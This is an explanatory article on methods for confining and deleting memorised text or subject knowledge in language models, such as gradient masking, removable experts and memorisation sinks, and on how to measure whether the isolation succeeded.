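| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
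| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |

The difference levels off once the general neurons have fully compensated for the memorisation neurons. In the example with the output of 10, the difference would level off at 3. The proof also requires every test input to overlap with the ordinary examples by a minimum amount, which does not follow from its stated assumptions. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for explaining co-adaptation, which arises because the memorisation neurons are active while the general neurons learn. A training method can prevent it by switching off the memorisation neurons for some of that time.

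### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, confine chosen text to chosen neurons with a method called selective gradient masking. They designate some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the target subject and divide the training data into three classes. Text is target if a classifier confidently assigns it to the subject, retained if the classifier confidently assigns it to something else, and unlabelled if the classifier is uncertain.

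| Training data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Target text | All weights active | Designated weights only |
| Retained text | Designated weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled text | All weights active | All weights |

Setting the designated weights to zero in the forward pass on retained text addresses the objection about co-adaptation. The other weights then have to produce the whole output, so in the earlier example they learn to contribute 10 instead of 7. Unlabelled text probably helps too, because it can change the designated weights so that they contribute little to ordinary text. In the test with repeated stories, the memorisation neurons never trained on ordinary text, so they could not learn this.

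Shilov and colleagues also block gradients at a different point. They calculate all the gradients as usual, then set those of the protected weights to zero before updating the weights. Cloud and colleagues instead mask the gradients of the neurons' activities, which has two side effects. First, blocking the gradient at a neuron also stops it from reaching earlier layers through that neuron, so weights that should learn from the text receive distorted gradients. Second, the mask does not protect the second table of weights in an MLP layer, which determines what each neuron adds to the output. The gradient for that table depends on how active the neuron is and on the gradient at the layer's output, and neither passes through the mask, so target text can still change what the general neurons add to the output.

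Shilov and colleagues' main experiment used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the target. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article to one subject, and biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. A random tenth of the other articles served as retained text, and the rest were unlabelled. In each layer, they designated 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology.

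After they set the designated weights to zero, the model was slightly worse on general topics such as culture, geography and history than a model trained normally on everything. To convert this difference into computation, they trained normal models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating computation to loss. The edited model's loss matched that of a normal model trained with about 5 per cent less computation (the paper also says 6 per cent). The deletion therefore did far less damage than in the earlier experiments, even with only a tenth of the other articles as retained text.

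Filtering out the biology articles before training did not have this drawback. With the same total computation, the filtered model spent more of its training on other subjects and ended up better on general topics than the normal model, by the equivalent of 10 per cent more computation. The older form of gradient routing did far worse in the same test. Its final losses on both biology and other subjects were roughly the same as the filtered model's a fifth of the way through training.

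The other objection still holds, because labelled biology articles never change the general weights. Deleting the designated weights therefore also deletes any general skill the model may have learned from those articles. Even before the deletion, the model's loss on biology articles was only as low as that of a normal model trained with 85 per cent less computation. Shilov and colleagues reduced this figure to 30 per cent by designating four times as many neurons and letting biology articles also change some shared weights, including the input embeddings. However, deletion then removed somewhat less of the model's biology knowledge.

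### How unlabelled text ends up in the designated weights

If a developer has labels for the target text, leaving that text out of training seems simpler than masking it. The argument for masking is strongest when the labels are incomplete. A filter does nothing about target text that it misses, and the model learns from it with all its weights. With gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues found that much of the knowledge in unlabelled text also went to the designated part of the model. They call this absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps:

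1. Training on labelled target text creates features in the designated weights that are useful for the whole subject.
2. These features are also active on related unlabelled text and improve the model's predictions there.
3. Because the error on that text is now smaller, the other weights have less reason to learn the same features.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single number in the model's internal representation, but the tokens "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number. A method that trains separate parts of the network on target and other text, and never activates both parts together, showed no absorption. This fits the explanation, because the second step requires the designated weights to be active on unlabelled text.

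Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target and every Spanish story labelled. They then gave it new stories in both languages without any masks, and divided the size of the gradient for each group of weights by the size of those weights. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated weights than in the others, while English stories produced larger ones in the other weights. The designated weights also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

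The evidence for the last step of the explanation is weaker. The other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English, so judging by size alone, an unlabelled Spanish story would still change them about as much as an English one. But size does not show what the change accomplishes, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that direction matters more. When they left some Spanish stories unlabelled during training, little of the Spanish seemed to end up outside the designated weights. English and Spanish are also unusually easy to tell apart, because most of their words differ.

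The Wikipedia experiment is a harder test, because articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology that the labels miss. The masked model trained on those articles too, but after deletion it was worse at biology than a filtered model, which was trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The masked model was better than the filtered model on the other three subjects. Absorption would produce this pattern, although some general damage from the deletion may have added to the loss on biology.

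### Letting general weights learn from the target text

A later method relaxes the rule that target text may never change the general weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module of extra neurons to every MLP layer for each of several subjects. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the general weights and the virology module are both active. The text always updates the module, and it updates the general weights with a fixed probability (0.5 in the main experiment). On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the general weights learn to work both with and without the modules.

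Raising the probability lets the general weights learn more from the target text, but also leaves more of the subject in the model after the module is removed. In a test with children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules, the compromise worked well. With at most one module switched on, the model's loss on the other 44 topics matched that of a normal model after 94 per cent of its training, compared with 96 per cent for separate models trained on filtered data. On one of the topics whose module was off, the figures were 61 per cent for the model with modules and 65 per cent for the filtered models.

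Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with virology in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With the module deleted, larger models fell further behind normal models of the same size on virology, but they were still better at it than smaller models with the module deleted. A model can learn a good deal about virology from general text.

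### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All these methods require training a model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move knowledge within a finished model instead. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Their procedure has four steps:

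1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router selects more often for target text than for general text, by the widest margin. Copy them as new experts and scale down the originals.
2. Continue training. Among the experts, target text changes only the new ones. On general text the new experts are unavailable, so the old ones have to manage without them.
3. At the same time, train the router to send target text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
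4. Delete the new experts, then apply a conventional unlearning method to what remains.

Jin and colleagues tested this on three models with 26 billion weights or more, using the biology questions in WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent of them right.

| Accuracy on WMDP biology questions | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
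| After deleting the new experts | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| After conventional unlearning alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| After both | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

Deleting the new experts without the unlearning step removed between a sixth and a third of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2 made almost no difference, so the drop in that model was not just the result of having fewer experts. Most of the knowledge was still in the old experts or in shared weights such as attention. The new experts also contained a lot of it, since accuracy rose from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent when Jin and colleagues put them back into the Qwen model after the unlearning step. Much of the knowledge was therefore in both places, so the new experts did not isolate the subject.

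The complete procedure also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 4 to 6 percentage points. More than half of this drop came from biology and health questions, which make up only 15 per cent of the test. The main advantage over conventional unlearning was that later fine-tuning on unrelated text brought back less of the removed knowledge.

### A subject area is not a memorised text

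These methods confine knowledge of a subject area rather than the exact wording of documents. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the model predicted new biology articles, not whether it could still recite the ones it had trained on. A method designed for subjects also succeeds when the model gets worse at predicting new text on the target subject, whereas someone deleting a memorised article wants the model to keep that ability.

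Strict masking puts an article's wording in the same weights as everything else the model learns from it, so deleting those weights removes both. All the articles on a subject share these weights, so a developer cannot delete one article and keep the others. Giving every document its own block would soon use up the neurons. At 64 neurons per layer, the size of the biology block, 100 documents would need 6,400 neurons per layer, and the Wikipedia model has only 4,096.

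Roland and colleagues let the general weights learn from part of the target text, which keeps more of the general skill but could also let those weights memorise the wording. If each repetition had a 0.5 probability of updating the general weights, a story repeated 128 times would update them about 64 times. That might be enough for them to memorise it, unless the module already predicted the story so well that they had little left to learn.

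## Memorisation sinks: neurons that switch on only for certain documents

Strict gradient masking stops the general neurons from learning anything from a repeated document. With memorisation sinks, every document changes the general neurons, but each document also has some extra neurons, its sinks, which are off while the model trains on most other documents. Ghosal and colleagues do not label information as general or specific to a document. They expect the specific part to collect in the sinks because other documents overwrite it less often there. An earlier workshop version, *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, tested the same idea on a small scale.

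### From a document's identifier to its sinks

The method has five steps:

1. In every MLP layer, designate some neurons as shared and the rest as a pool of sinks.
2. Give each document an identifier. In the small experiment this was the document's position in the dataset. In the larger runs it was a hash of the document's tokens, which is a number calculated so that identical documents always get the same one.
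3. Use the identifier as the seed of a pseudo-random number generator that selects a fixed share of the sinks. The same seed always gives the same selection, so every repetition of a document uses the same sinks.
4. Train on the document with all the shared neurons and its own sinks on, and with the other sinks set to zero.
5. After training, delete the whole pool.

For an input x from document d, the layer calculates

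$$\mathrm{MLP}(x,d)=W_{\text{proj}}\big(m(d)\odot\phi(W_{\text{fc}}\,x)\big)$$

W_fc and W_proj are the layer's first and second weight matrices, φ is the non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's activity by its entry in the mask m(d). The mask is 1 for every shared neuron and for the sinks selected for d, and 0 for all other sinks. After training, it is 0 for every sink.

When a sink is off for a document, it adds nothing to the prediction, and the gradients for its weights in both tables are zero. Training on that document therefore changes the sink only through weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The attention layers and embeddings have no mask, so every document can change them.

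Take three documents and a pool of ten sinks, three of which are on for each document. Suppose the generator makes these selections:

| Document | Sinks that are on |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 |
| B | 2, 4, 9 |
| C | 3, 7, 10 |

The model trains on A many times and on B and C once each. Sink 1 changes only when the model trains on A, while sink 4 also changes once for B and sink 7 once for C. Sinks 5, 6 and 8 are never on. The shared neurons change at every step. Deleting the pool removes everything stored in the ten sinks. A developer who wanted to delete only A could switch off sinks 1, 4 and 7, but B and C would then each lose one of their three sinks.

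The overlap is much larger in practice. In the small experiment, each layer had 4,096 MLP neurons. About 1,230 of these were sinks, and about 370 sinks were on for any one story. Two stories shared about 110 sinks on average, and each sink was on for about 6,000 of the 20,100 different stories. On their project page, Ghosal and colleagues say this approximates the ideal of giving every document its own private neurons. They also contrast it with mixture-of-experts models, whose learned router gives the developer no direct control over where memorised text is stored.

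### Why specific information should collect in the sinks

Training steps on different documents reinforce what those documents share, such as grammar, but tend to undo what is specific to one of them. In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec found that language models forget many memorised examples as training continues and sometimes memorise them again later, in repeated cycles. Examples memorised early were more likely to stay memorised.

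A simple calculation shows how sinks could change this cycle. Suppose predicting a memorised word requires the neurons to contribute 10 units. Each time the model trains on the document, it corrects the whole remaining error. Before the document appears again, training on other text removes half of what the shared neurons had learned about the word. In an ordinary network, the contribution therefore swings between 5 and 10 units.

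Now let the shared neurons and the sinks each make half of every correction, and let other text remove only a tenth of what the sinks learned. After enough repetitions, the contributions settle into this cycle:

| | Ordinary network | Shared neurons | Sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the document appears | 5 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Just after the model trains on it | 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 |

After the sinks are deleted, the shared neurons still hold between 0.8 and 1.7 units. They hold so little because the sinks retain most of the information between repetitions. When the document appears again, the error is 1.7 units, compared with 5 in the ordinary network, so the shared neurons have less to learn.

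The advantage depends on other text removing less from the sinks than from the shared neurons. If other text also removed half of what the sinks had learned, each group would swing between 2.5 and 5 units, and deleting the sinks would leave much more behind. If other text removed nothing from either group, the first correction would put 5 units in each, where they would stay.

Sinks may isolate rarely repeated documents less well than documents that appear a hundred times. Eichin and colleagues found that other text had little effect, on average, on sequences that Pythia had memorised from five or fewer copies. The forgetting that should clear memorised text out of the shared neurons may therefore be weak for such sequences.

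Ghosal and colleagues tested part of this explanation by repeating a single story every 40 steps during training and tracking the loss on it with its sinks on. Later in training, the loss under ordinary training still rose and fell sharply between repetitions. With sinks, it stayed lower and fluctuated less, so the sinks were retaining something about the story. But because the loss was measured with the sinks on, it doesn't show how much the shared neurons had also memorised.

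The changing selection of sinks should also limit co-adaptation, since the shared neurons cannot depend on any particular sink being on. They could still depend on the sinks' average contribution, because about 370 sinks per layer are on for each story in the small experiment. Unlike in selective gradient masking, the model never trains with all the removable neurons off, as they will be after deletion.

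### What the accumulation theorem guarantees

Ghosal and colleagues also prove that memorised information accumulates in the sinks of a simplified network, under these assumptions:

1. The network has two tables of weights and no non-linear function between them. Only the second table learns, starting from zero and training on one example at a time.
2. Each possible next token has its own output direction, at right angles to all the others. The token that follows the repeated sequence never follows any other sequence.
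3. The hidden activations for the repeated sequence resemble those for every other example, so that their inner product is always positive, both in the shared neurons and in the sinks.
4. The weights stay bounded, which keeps every output probability between two limits, c_min and c_max.

Training on the repeated sequence raises the score that the network converts into a probability for the sequence's next token. Training on any other example lowers that score, because training reduces the probabilities of tokens that did not come next in that example, and the repeated sequence has similar activations.

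Let the repeated sequence appear k times in N steps, and let the sinks be on for a fraction ρ of the other examples. At the end of training, the contributions of the two groups to the score satisfy

$$s_{\text{shared}}\le\gamma\big[k(1-c_{\min})-(N-k)\,\epsilon_{\text{shared}}\,c_{\min}\big]$$

$$s_{\text{sinks}}\ge\gamma\big[k(1-c_{\max})-\rho\,(N-k)\,\epsilon_{\text{sinks}}\,c_{\max}\big]$$

γ is the learning rate. In the first line, ε is the smallest inner product between the repeated sequence's activations and those of another example. The paper uses the smallest value in the second line too, but a lower bound on what remains in the sinks requires the largest value. In each line, the first term comes from learning and the second from forgetting. The factor ρ reduces forgetting in the sinks, so they retain more when they are on less often.

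The theorem's limit for the shared neurons does not contain ρ, and the same limit would hold in a network where every neuron was always on. The theorem therefore does not prove that adding sinks reduces what the shared neurons memorise, which is the effect that matters for deletion.

The conditions for a guaranteed separation are also far from those of the experiments. When the similarities are equal in both groups, the sinks' lower limit can exceed the shared neurons' upper limit only if ρ is smaller than c_min/c_max. Suppose a network with 1,000 possible tokens gives a memorised token a probability of 0.99. The other 999 tokens share the remaining 0.01, so the smallest probability is at most about 0.00001, and ρ has to be below about 0.00001. In the small experiment, ρ was 0.3. The theorem supports the idea that sinks forget less when they are on less often, but it can't be used to predict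 how much memorised text will remain in a real model after deletion.

### One hundred repeated stories

The small experiment used the same 344-million-weight model and mixture of stories as the localisation tests, with 100 stories repeated 128 times. Ghosal and colleagues made 70 per cent of the MLP neurons shared and switched on 30 per cent of the sinks for each story. They deleted all the sinks before measuring the results.

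The model predicted new stories about as well as a model trained normally on the same mixture, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. It did so even though deleting the pool had removed about 60 million weights, more than a sixth of the model. The shared neurons had therefore learned something general from the repeated stories, which had not happened under gradient masking.

Deleting the pool removed only part of the memorised text. The loss on the repeated stories was then about 66 per cent of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. If that model had a loss of 1.5 nats per token, the loss after deletion would be about 1.0. Over a 200-token story, the model would keep an advantage of roughly 150 bits, out of the 430 that perfect memorisation would give.

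Late in training, the loss on the repeated stories, measured with the pool deleted, began to rise even though the model was still training on them. This fits the proposed mechanism well, since the shared neurons seem to have memorised some of the text at first and then lost it. The amount of memorised text left after deletion may therefore depend on how long training continues.

For the same damage to the prediction of new stories, memorisation sinks removed more memorisation than Hard Concrete or integrated gradients, the two localisation methods that Ghosal and colleagues applied to the ordinary model. The comparison with gradient masking is less fair, because they chose the settings for sinks that gave the lowest loss on new stories after deletion, but chose those for gradient masking by the loss before deletion. Some of the advantage of sinks over gradient masking could come from this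 difference.

### Larger models trained mostly on web text

For the larger runs, Ghosal and colleagues trained two models from the SmolLM family of small open models from scratch. One had 360 million weights and trained on 1 billion tokens, and the other had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection. They added 5,000 documents from TinyStories, the source of the children's stories in the small experiment, to represent a scarce source that a developer repeats on purpose. Ghosal and colleagues describe the repeated documents as Wikipedia articles on the project page, but as TinyStories documents in the paper.

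Sinks were harder to add at this scale because one training sequence could contain several documents. The program stored a document identifier with each token and calculated a mask for each token during training. All layers used the same mask for a given token, which saved computation.

Ghosal and colleagues compared three kinds of training: repeating the stories in an ordinary model, using each story once, and repeating the stories in a model with sinks. Repetition in the ordinary model improved its predictions of new stories, but its loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones.

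With the pool deleted, the models trained with sinks predicted new stories about as well as the deduplicated models, or better. Their loss on new stories was comparable to that of models trained with ordinary repetition. They also closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones. For example, if the loss were 1.5 on new stories and 0.0075 on repeated ones, closing half the gap would raise the loss on repeated stories to about 0.75.

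Ghosal and colleagues call this the first proof of concept on real data that a model can generalise and isolate memorised text at the same time, although the repeated stories are machine-written. The evidence for generalisation is strongest where sinks outperform deduplication. Where the two perform equally well, a developer could get a model that predicts new stories just as well by training on each document once, and would have less memorised text to remove.

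The benefit of sinks over ordinary training was larger when the stories appeared 20 times. This fits the forgetting explanation, because more repetitions give the sinks more chances to take over from the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for all three kinds of training, but for the models with sinks they also tuned the pool size and active share, choosing from 12 combinations. The main comparison tests story prediction, so it does not show whether deleting the pool harmed arithmetic or the recall of rare facts.

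### When isolation weakens

In the small mixture of stories, Ghosal and colleagues varied the share of sinks that were on for each document. Results were similar across most settings, and 30 per cent worked best. At 70 per cent, much more of the memorised text stayed in the model after deletion. They attribute this to weaker shielding from interference, since training on 70 per cent of the documents then changes each sink. A smaller share reduces interference but leaves fewer neurons to memorise each document.

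Model size mainly affected how much deleting the pool harmed predictions on new stories. After the deletion, models of every size tested had a fairly high loss on the repeated stories. But smaller models predicted new stories worse than ordinary models of the same size, and this difference grew as the models shrank. They may have had too few shared neurons left to do without the pool. Even so, they did better than the localisation methods.

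The method also depends on a document keeping the same identifier each time it is repeated. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by replacing a repeated story's identifier at random, with a fixed probability each time it appeared. Isolation still worked at error rates of up to 10 per cent but was much weaker at 50 per cent. A story repeated 128 times appears with the wrong sinks about 13 times at a 10 per cent error rate and about 64 times at 50 per cent. When the wrong sinks are on, most of the story's usual sinks are off, so the model's prediction error is larger and the shared neurons have more to learn.

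The result at 50 per cent also shows that the consistent link between a document and its sinks accounts for at least part of the reduction in memorisation. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, is a common way to reduce overfitting, so having many neurons off at each step might explain some of the reduction. It cannot explain all of it, because just as many neurons were off in the runs with wrong identifiers.

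Near-copies cause the same problem as wrong identifiers. Changing one token of a document normally changes its hash, so the altered copy gets an unrelated selection of sinks. The shared neurons train on both versions, and whatever the versions have in common can look like general information. A developer would have to find the near-copies and give them a common identifier. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on metadata that groups repeated documents, and that it is still unknown how well the method tolerates errors at larger scales.

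Ghosal and colleagues also note that most of their experiments were small and controlled, so the effect on abilities that appear only in larger models is unknown. They did not test whether someone determined to extract the memorised text could recover it after the sinks were deleted. On the project page, they add that they mainly tested deleting all the sinks together and left removing particular documents to future work.

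### Sinks for individual sources

No independent team appears to have published a replication of memorisation sinks by early December 2026. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) also combines shared weights with weights that are active only for certain documents, but its purpose is to store rare knowledge efficiently. It selects the extra weights by content, so documents on similar subjects use the same ones. Memorisation sinks are assigned to documents at random, so similar documents don't systematically share them.

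*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) is the main successor, by the same three researchers. It gives each source its own selection of sinks so that a developer can disable one source and keep the others. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights for seven passes over Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and 100 of the sinks were on for each article. Two articles therefore had only 1.25 sinks in common on average.

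This model keeps its sinks after training. The program compares a prompt with the training sources and switches on the sinks of the most similar one. To make the model forget an article, the program uses the sinks of the next most similar article instead.

Ghosal and colleagues tested memorisation sinks with fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, comparing the probability of the right answer with those of plausible wrong ones. Disabling an article's sinks had little effect on facts that also appeared in other articles, but it made the right answer much less likely for most facts found only in that article. The model could still predict some of these facts, but so could a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods based on further gradient steps harmed recall of facts in related articles about as much as recall of facts in the target article.

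In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. With the books' sinks switched off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model trained without them. The two models also gave similar results when the researchers searched for prompts that would draw out the books' text, and when they trained both models further on part of the books. The larger runs of 2025 did not include the prompt search, the further training or a comparison model trained without the stories.

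The Harry Potter results concern knowledge of the books more than word-for-word memorisation. With the sinks on, the model continues the opening of the first book by mentioning Hogwarts and Dudley, but it departs from the original wording straight away. A model that could recite whole chapters would be a harder test, because the shared neurons would have had many more chances to memorise the wording.

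Switching off a source's sinks also leaves their weights in the model, and anyone who has the weights and the source's identifier can switch the sinks on again. Ghosal and colleagues say a developer could permanently set those weights to zero, but their tests only switch to another source's sinks. Permanent deletion would also affect other sources. Zeroing one article's sinks removes 1.25 per cent of the pool. If each article's sinks are selected independently, 100 such deletions would remove about 72 per cent of the pool, and each remaining article would lose about 72 of its 100 sinks on average.

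A larger pool would reduce this damage and also seems to improve isolation. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, greater overlap between articles' sinks let slightly more article-specific information into the shared neurons. Increasing the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250, with the overlap held constant, helped the model learn more facts without making them consistently harder to remove.

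The developer still has to define the sources before training. If the developer assigns sinks by article and a court later orders one person's details removed from thousands of articles, no selection of sinks matches the request. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle such requests and how to keep sources separate during fine-tuning.

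## Which measurements count as evidence of isolation

Claims that a part of a model isolates a memorised text usually rest on a short argument:

1. Switching off a part P raises the model's loss on the memorised text.
2. The model's loss on held-out text stays about the same.
3. So P held the memorised text, and general ability did not need P.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Loss on the memorised text may have risen only part of the way to that of a model that never trained on it. A few badly predicted tokens may account for the whole rise. Switching off any other part of the same size might have had the same effect. Held-out loss is an average, so it may barely change even if the model gets worse at arithmetic or recalling rare facts.

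Some studies count the passages a model recites instead of measuring its loss, which adds another source of error. Eichin and colleagues started from a published list of sequences that Pythia had memorised, but their unedited models failed to reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the sampled sequences, which they attribute to small numerical differences in hardware and software. A researcher who took the "before" figure from such a list and measured the "after" figure on another machine would therefore measure some apparent forgetting even in an unedited model.

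### The share of the gap closed

Ghosal and colleagues describe an edit by two changes in loss. Sequence forgetting, F, is the change on the memorised text x, and model degradation, D, is the change on held-out text V:

$$F=L(\theta_{\setminus P},x)-L(\theta,x)\qquad\qquad D=L(\theta_{\setminus P},V)-L(\theta,V)$$

As before, θ is the model and θ∖P is the same model with P switched off. Here, a positive D means damage. Ghosal and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their sign is reversed.

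Sequence forgetting does not show how much memorised text is left, because complete forgetting takes a much larger rise for a random canary than for a simple story. Dividing by the rise that complete forgetting would require gives the share of the gap closed:

$$G=\frac{L(\theta_{\setminus P},x)-L(\theta,x)}{L(\theta_{\text{ref}},x)-L(\theta,x)}$$

Suppose a story has a loss of 0.01 nats per token before deletion and 1.0 afterwards, and a reference model gives it a loss of 1.5. Sequence forgetting is 0.99, and deletion has closed 0.99/1.49, or about two thirds, of the gap to the reference model. Memorisation sinks closed about the same share in the small experiment with repeated stories.

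Two thirds is substantial forgetting by the standard of an extraction test. A 50-token passage from the story now has a probability of e^−50, about 2 in 10^22, so nobody will extract it by sampling, and the test would show complete success. But the reference model assigns the same passage a probability of e^−75. The passage is still e^25 times more likely under the edited model, or about 72 billion times, which is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on it.

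Such results are also commonly reported as a share of the reference loss, which differs from the share of the gap. The two nearly agree in the example because the loss started near zero. If the model had only partly memorised the story, with a loss of 0.75 before deletion and 1.0 after it, the final loss would be 67 per cent of the reference loss, but only a third of the gap would have closed.

Measuring model degradation also requires a suitable baseline. A training method can weaken a model before any deletion, as gradient masking did in the test with repeated stories. If such a model has a held-out loss of 2.0 both before and after deletion, D is zero, even though an ordinary model trained on the same data might reach 1.6. For memorisation sinks, Ghosal and colleagues therefore measure degradation against an ordinary model trained on the same repeated stories.

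### When the loss rises too far

A share above 100 per cent means that the edited model predicts the text worse than a model that never trained on it. This is also a failure, because an outsider can look for text that the model predicts unusually badly.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested whether an attacker could recognise deleted data in this way. They applied eleven unlearning methods to models that had learned facts about made-up authors. They scored how abnormal each model's answers looked and calculated the probability that an answer about deleted data would score higher than an answer about other data. At 0.5, the attacker learns nothing from the score. For two methods, the probability was about 0.4, so answers about deleted data tended to look slightly more normal than the others. An attacker can exploit that too, by guessing that the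 more normal answers are about deleted data. Tiwary and colleagues therefore measured the distance from 0.5 in either direction, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across the methods.

They also describe a check that only the developer can run, since it requires both the original and the edited model. For each token of an answer, the developer calculates how far the edit lowered its log-probability:

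$$g_t=\ln p_{\text{before}}(y_t)-\ln p_{\text{after}}(y_t)$$

If the average is high for the deleted data and near zero for the rest, the edit affected the intended data. This check measures sequence forgetting one answer at a time, and it has the same weakness. In one test, RMU, an unlearning method that alters a model's internal values, scored 0.999 on this check but only 0.476 on resistance to the attacker. The best score on both is 1.

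Averaging G over many texts can hide errors in opposite directions. If the deletion closes 40 per cent of the gap for half the stories and 160 per cent for the other half, the average is a perfect 100 per cent, although the deletion failed for every story. Researchers should report the share of the gap closed for each story, or at least how widely it varies.

### What the reference model should train on instead

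The reference model determines what counts as complete forgetting. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and does not count sequences that the earlier version could already reproduce.

For repeated documents, the reference model could train without them and with nothing in their place, see each one once, or train on other documents from the same source instead. The choice matters because a model learns general skill from the repeated documents as well as their wording. Suppose that repeating 100 children's stories lowers a model's loss on new stories from 1.7 to 1.5, while its loss on the repeated ones falls to 0.01. An ideal deletion would remove the wording but keep the skill, leaving a loss of 1.5 on both repeated and new stories, whereas a cruder deletion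 that also removed the skill would leave a loss of 1.7 on both.

| What the reference model trains on | Its loss on the repeated stories | Gap closed by the ideal deletion | Gap closed by the crude deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in place of the stories | 1.70 | 88% | 100% |
| Each story once | 1.55 | 97% | 110% |
| Other stories, repeated as often | 1.50 | 100% | 113% |

If nothing replaces the stories, the reference model lacks both their wording and the skill they teach. Compared with this model, the ideal deletion seems to leave 12 per cent of the memorised text behind, while the crude deletion gets a perfect score because it destroys the skill.

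Deduplication would give a developer a model trained on each story only once. This model is the right standard for deciding whether repetition was worthwhile, but a poor one for judging deletion, because one exposure can leave a trace. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models from Pythia 1.4B, and after a single pass the models had memorised from 0.015 per cent of the sequences in general web text to 4.6 per cent in emails, though duplicated and template text probably explains part of the higher figure. In the table, the model trained once on each story looks like a nearly correct reference only because two errors offset each other. Its weaker general skill raises its loss on the stories, while having trained on them once lowers it.

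The best reference for separating lost memory from lost generalisation is a model trained on other stories in place of the originals. The replacements should be repeated as often as the originals, because a model trained on thousands of different stories would learn more than it could from repeated ones. A simple design would split 200 stories at random into sets A and B, then train one model with A repeated and another with B repeated. Each model would be the reference for the other's stories, and the two should have about the same general skill. No isolation study appears to have tried this, so the case for it rests on reasoning about the design.

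The Hubble models come close. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned some passages no copies, and these come from the same sources as the repeated passages. Each model with inserted text also has a standard counterpart without it, trained on almost the same text in the same order. After inserting a passage, Wei and colleagues trimmed the surrounding training sequence to its original length, so both models process the same number of tokens. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, because a standard model trained on such copies would not be a clean reference.

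In these models, the inserted text makes up at most 0.08 per cent of the training data. Leaving it out should hardly affect general skill, so the standard model is a good reference for individual passages. In the small experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, the repeated stories made up 39 per cent of the training documents, so the choice of reference could change the result considerably.

A further check is to compare the edited model's losses on repeated and new stories. If the researcher chose the repeated stories at random, the two losses should be equal on average once the memorised wording is gone. Suppose deletion brings the loss on repeated stories to 1.5, the reference level, but raises the loss on new stories to 2.0. The share of the gap closed is 100 per cent, yet the model still predicts the repeated stories better by 0.5 nats per token. Deletion removed only part of the memorised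 wording, and general damage to the model caused the rest of the rise in loss.

A model trained with nothing in place of the stories is still useful for measuring how much general skill survives. A suitable ratio would be

$$K=\frac{L(\theta_{\text{without}},V)-L(\theta_{\setminus P},V)}{L(\theta_{\text{without}},V)-L(\theta_{\text{ordinary}},V)}$$

where θ_without is that model and θ_ordinary is an ordinary model trained with the repeats. With losses on new stories of 1.7 and 1.5 for these two models and 1.54 for the edited one, the edited model has kept 80 per cent of what repetition taught. Model degradation would be only 0.04 nats, which could look negligible next to a large amount of forgetting. Isolation requires both G and K to be close to 100 per cent.

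### A few ruined tokens

A model may still have memorised much of a text even if its average loss on that text matches the reference exactly. Take a 50-token passage in which 45 tokens still have a loss of 0.01 and the other five have a loss of 14.9, a probability of about one in three million each. The average loss is 1.5. The model would not reproduce this passage unaided, but anyone who supplied the five missing tokens at the right points could get the rest.

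Deleting neurons can cause such errors if it disturbs the model's general preference for certain words. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the loss after deletion. They add one adjustable number to the model's score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and keep all the other weights fixed. They then choose these numbers to minimise

$$L_{\text{forget}}+100\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

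where the two terms are the losses on text the model should forget and on text it should still predict well. The factor of 100 prevents the adjustment from lowering the first loss at the expense of the second. If the deletion merely made "virus" too unlikely everywhere, one number can repair that, and the loss falls again. The numbers do not depend on context, so they cannot restore the order of words in a memorised passage. What remains after calibration is therefore better evidence of forgetting.

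The adjustment could still learn which words are common in the memorised text, such as the names of a story's characters. Shilov and colleagues calibrate the models trained on filtered data in the same way, which keeps the comparison fair. A test on memorised stories should also calibrate the reference model.

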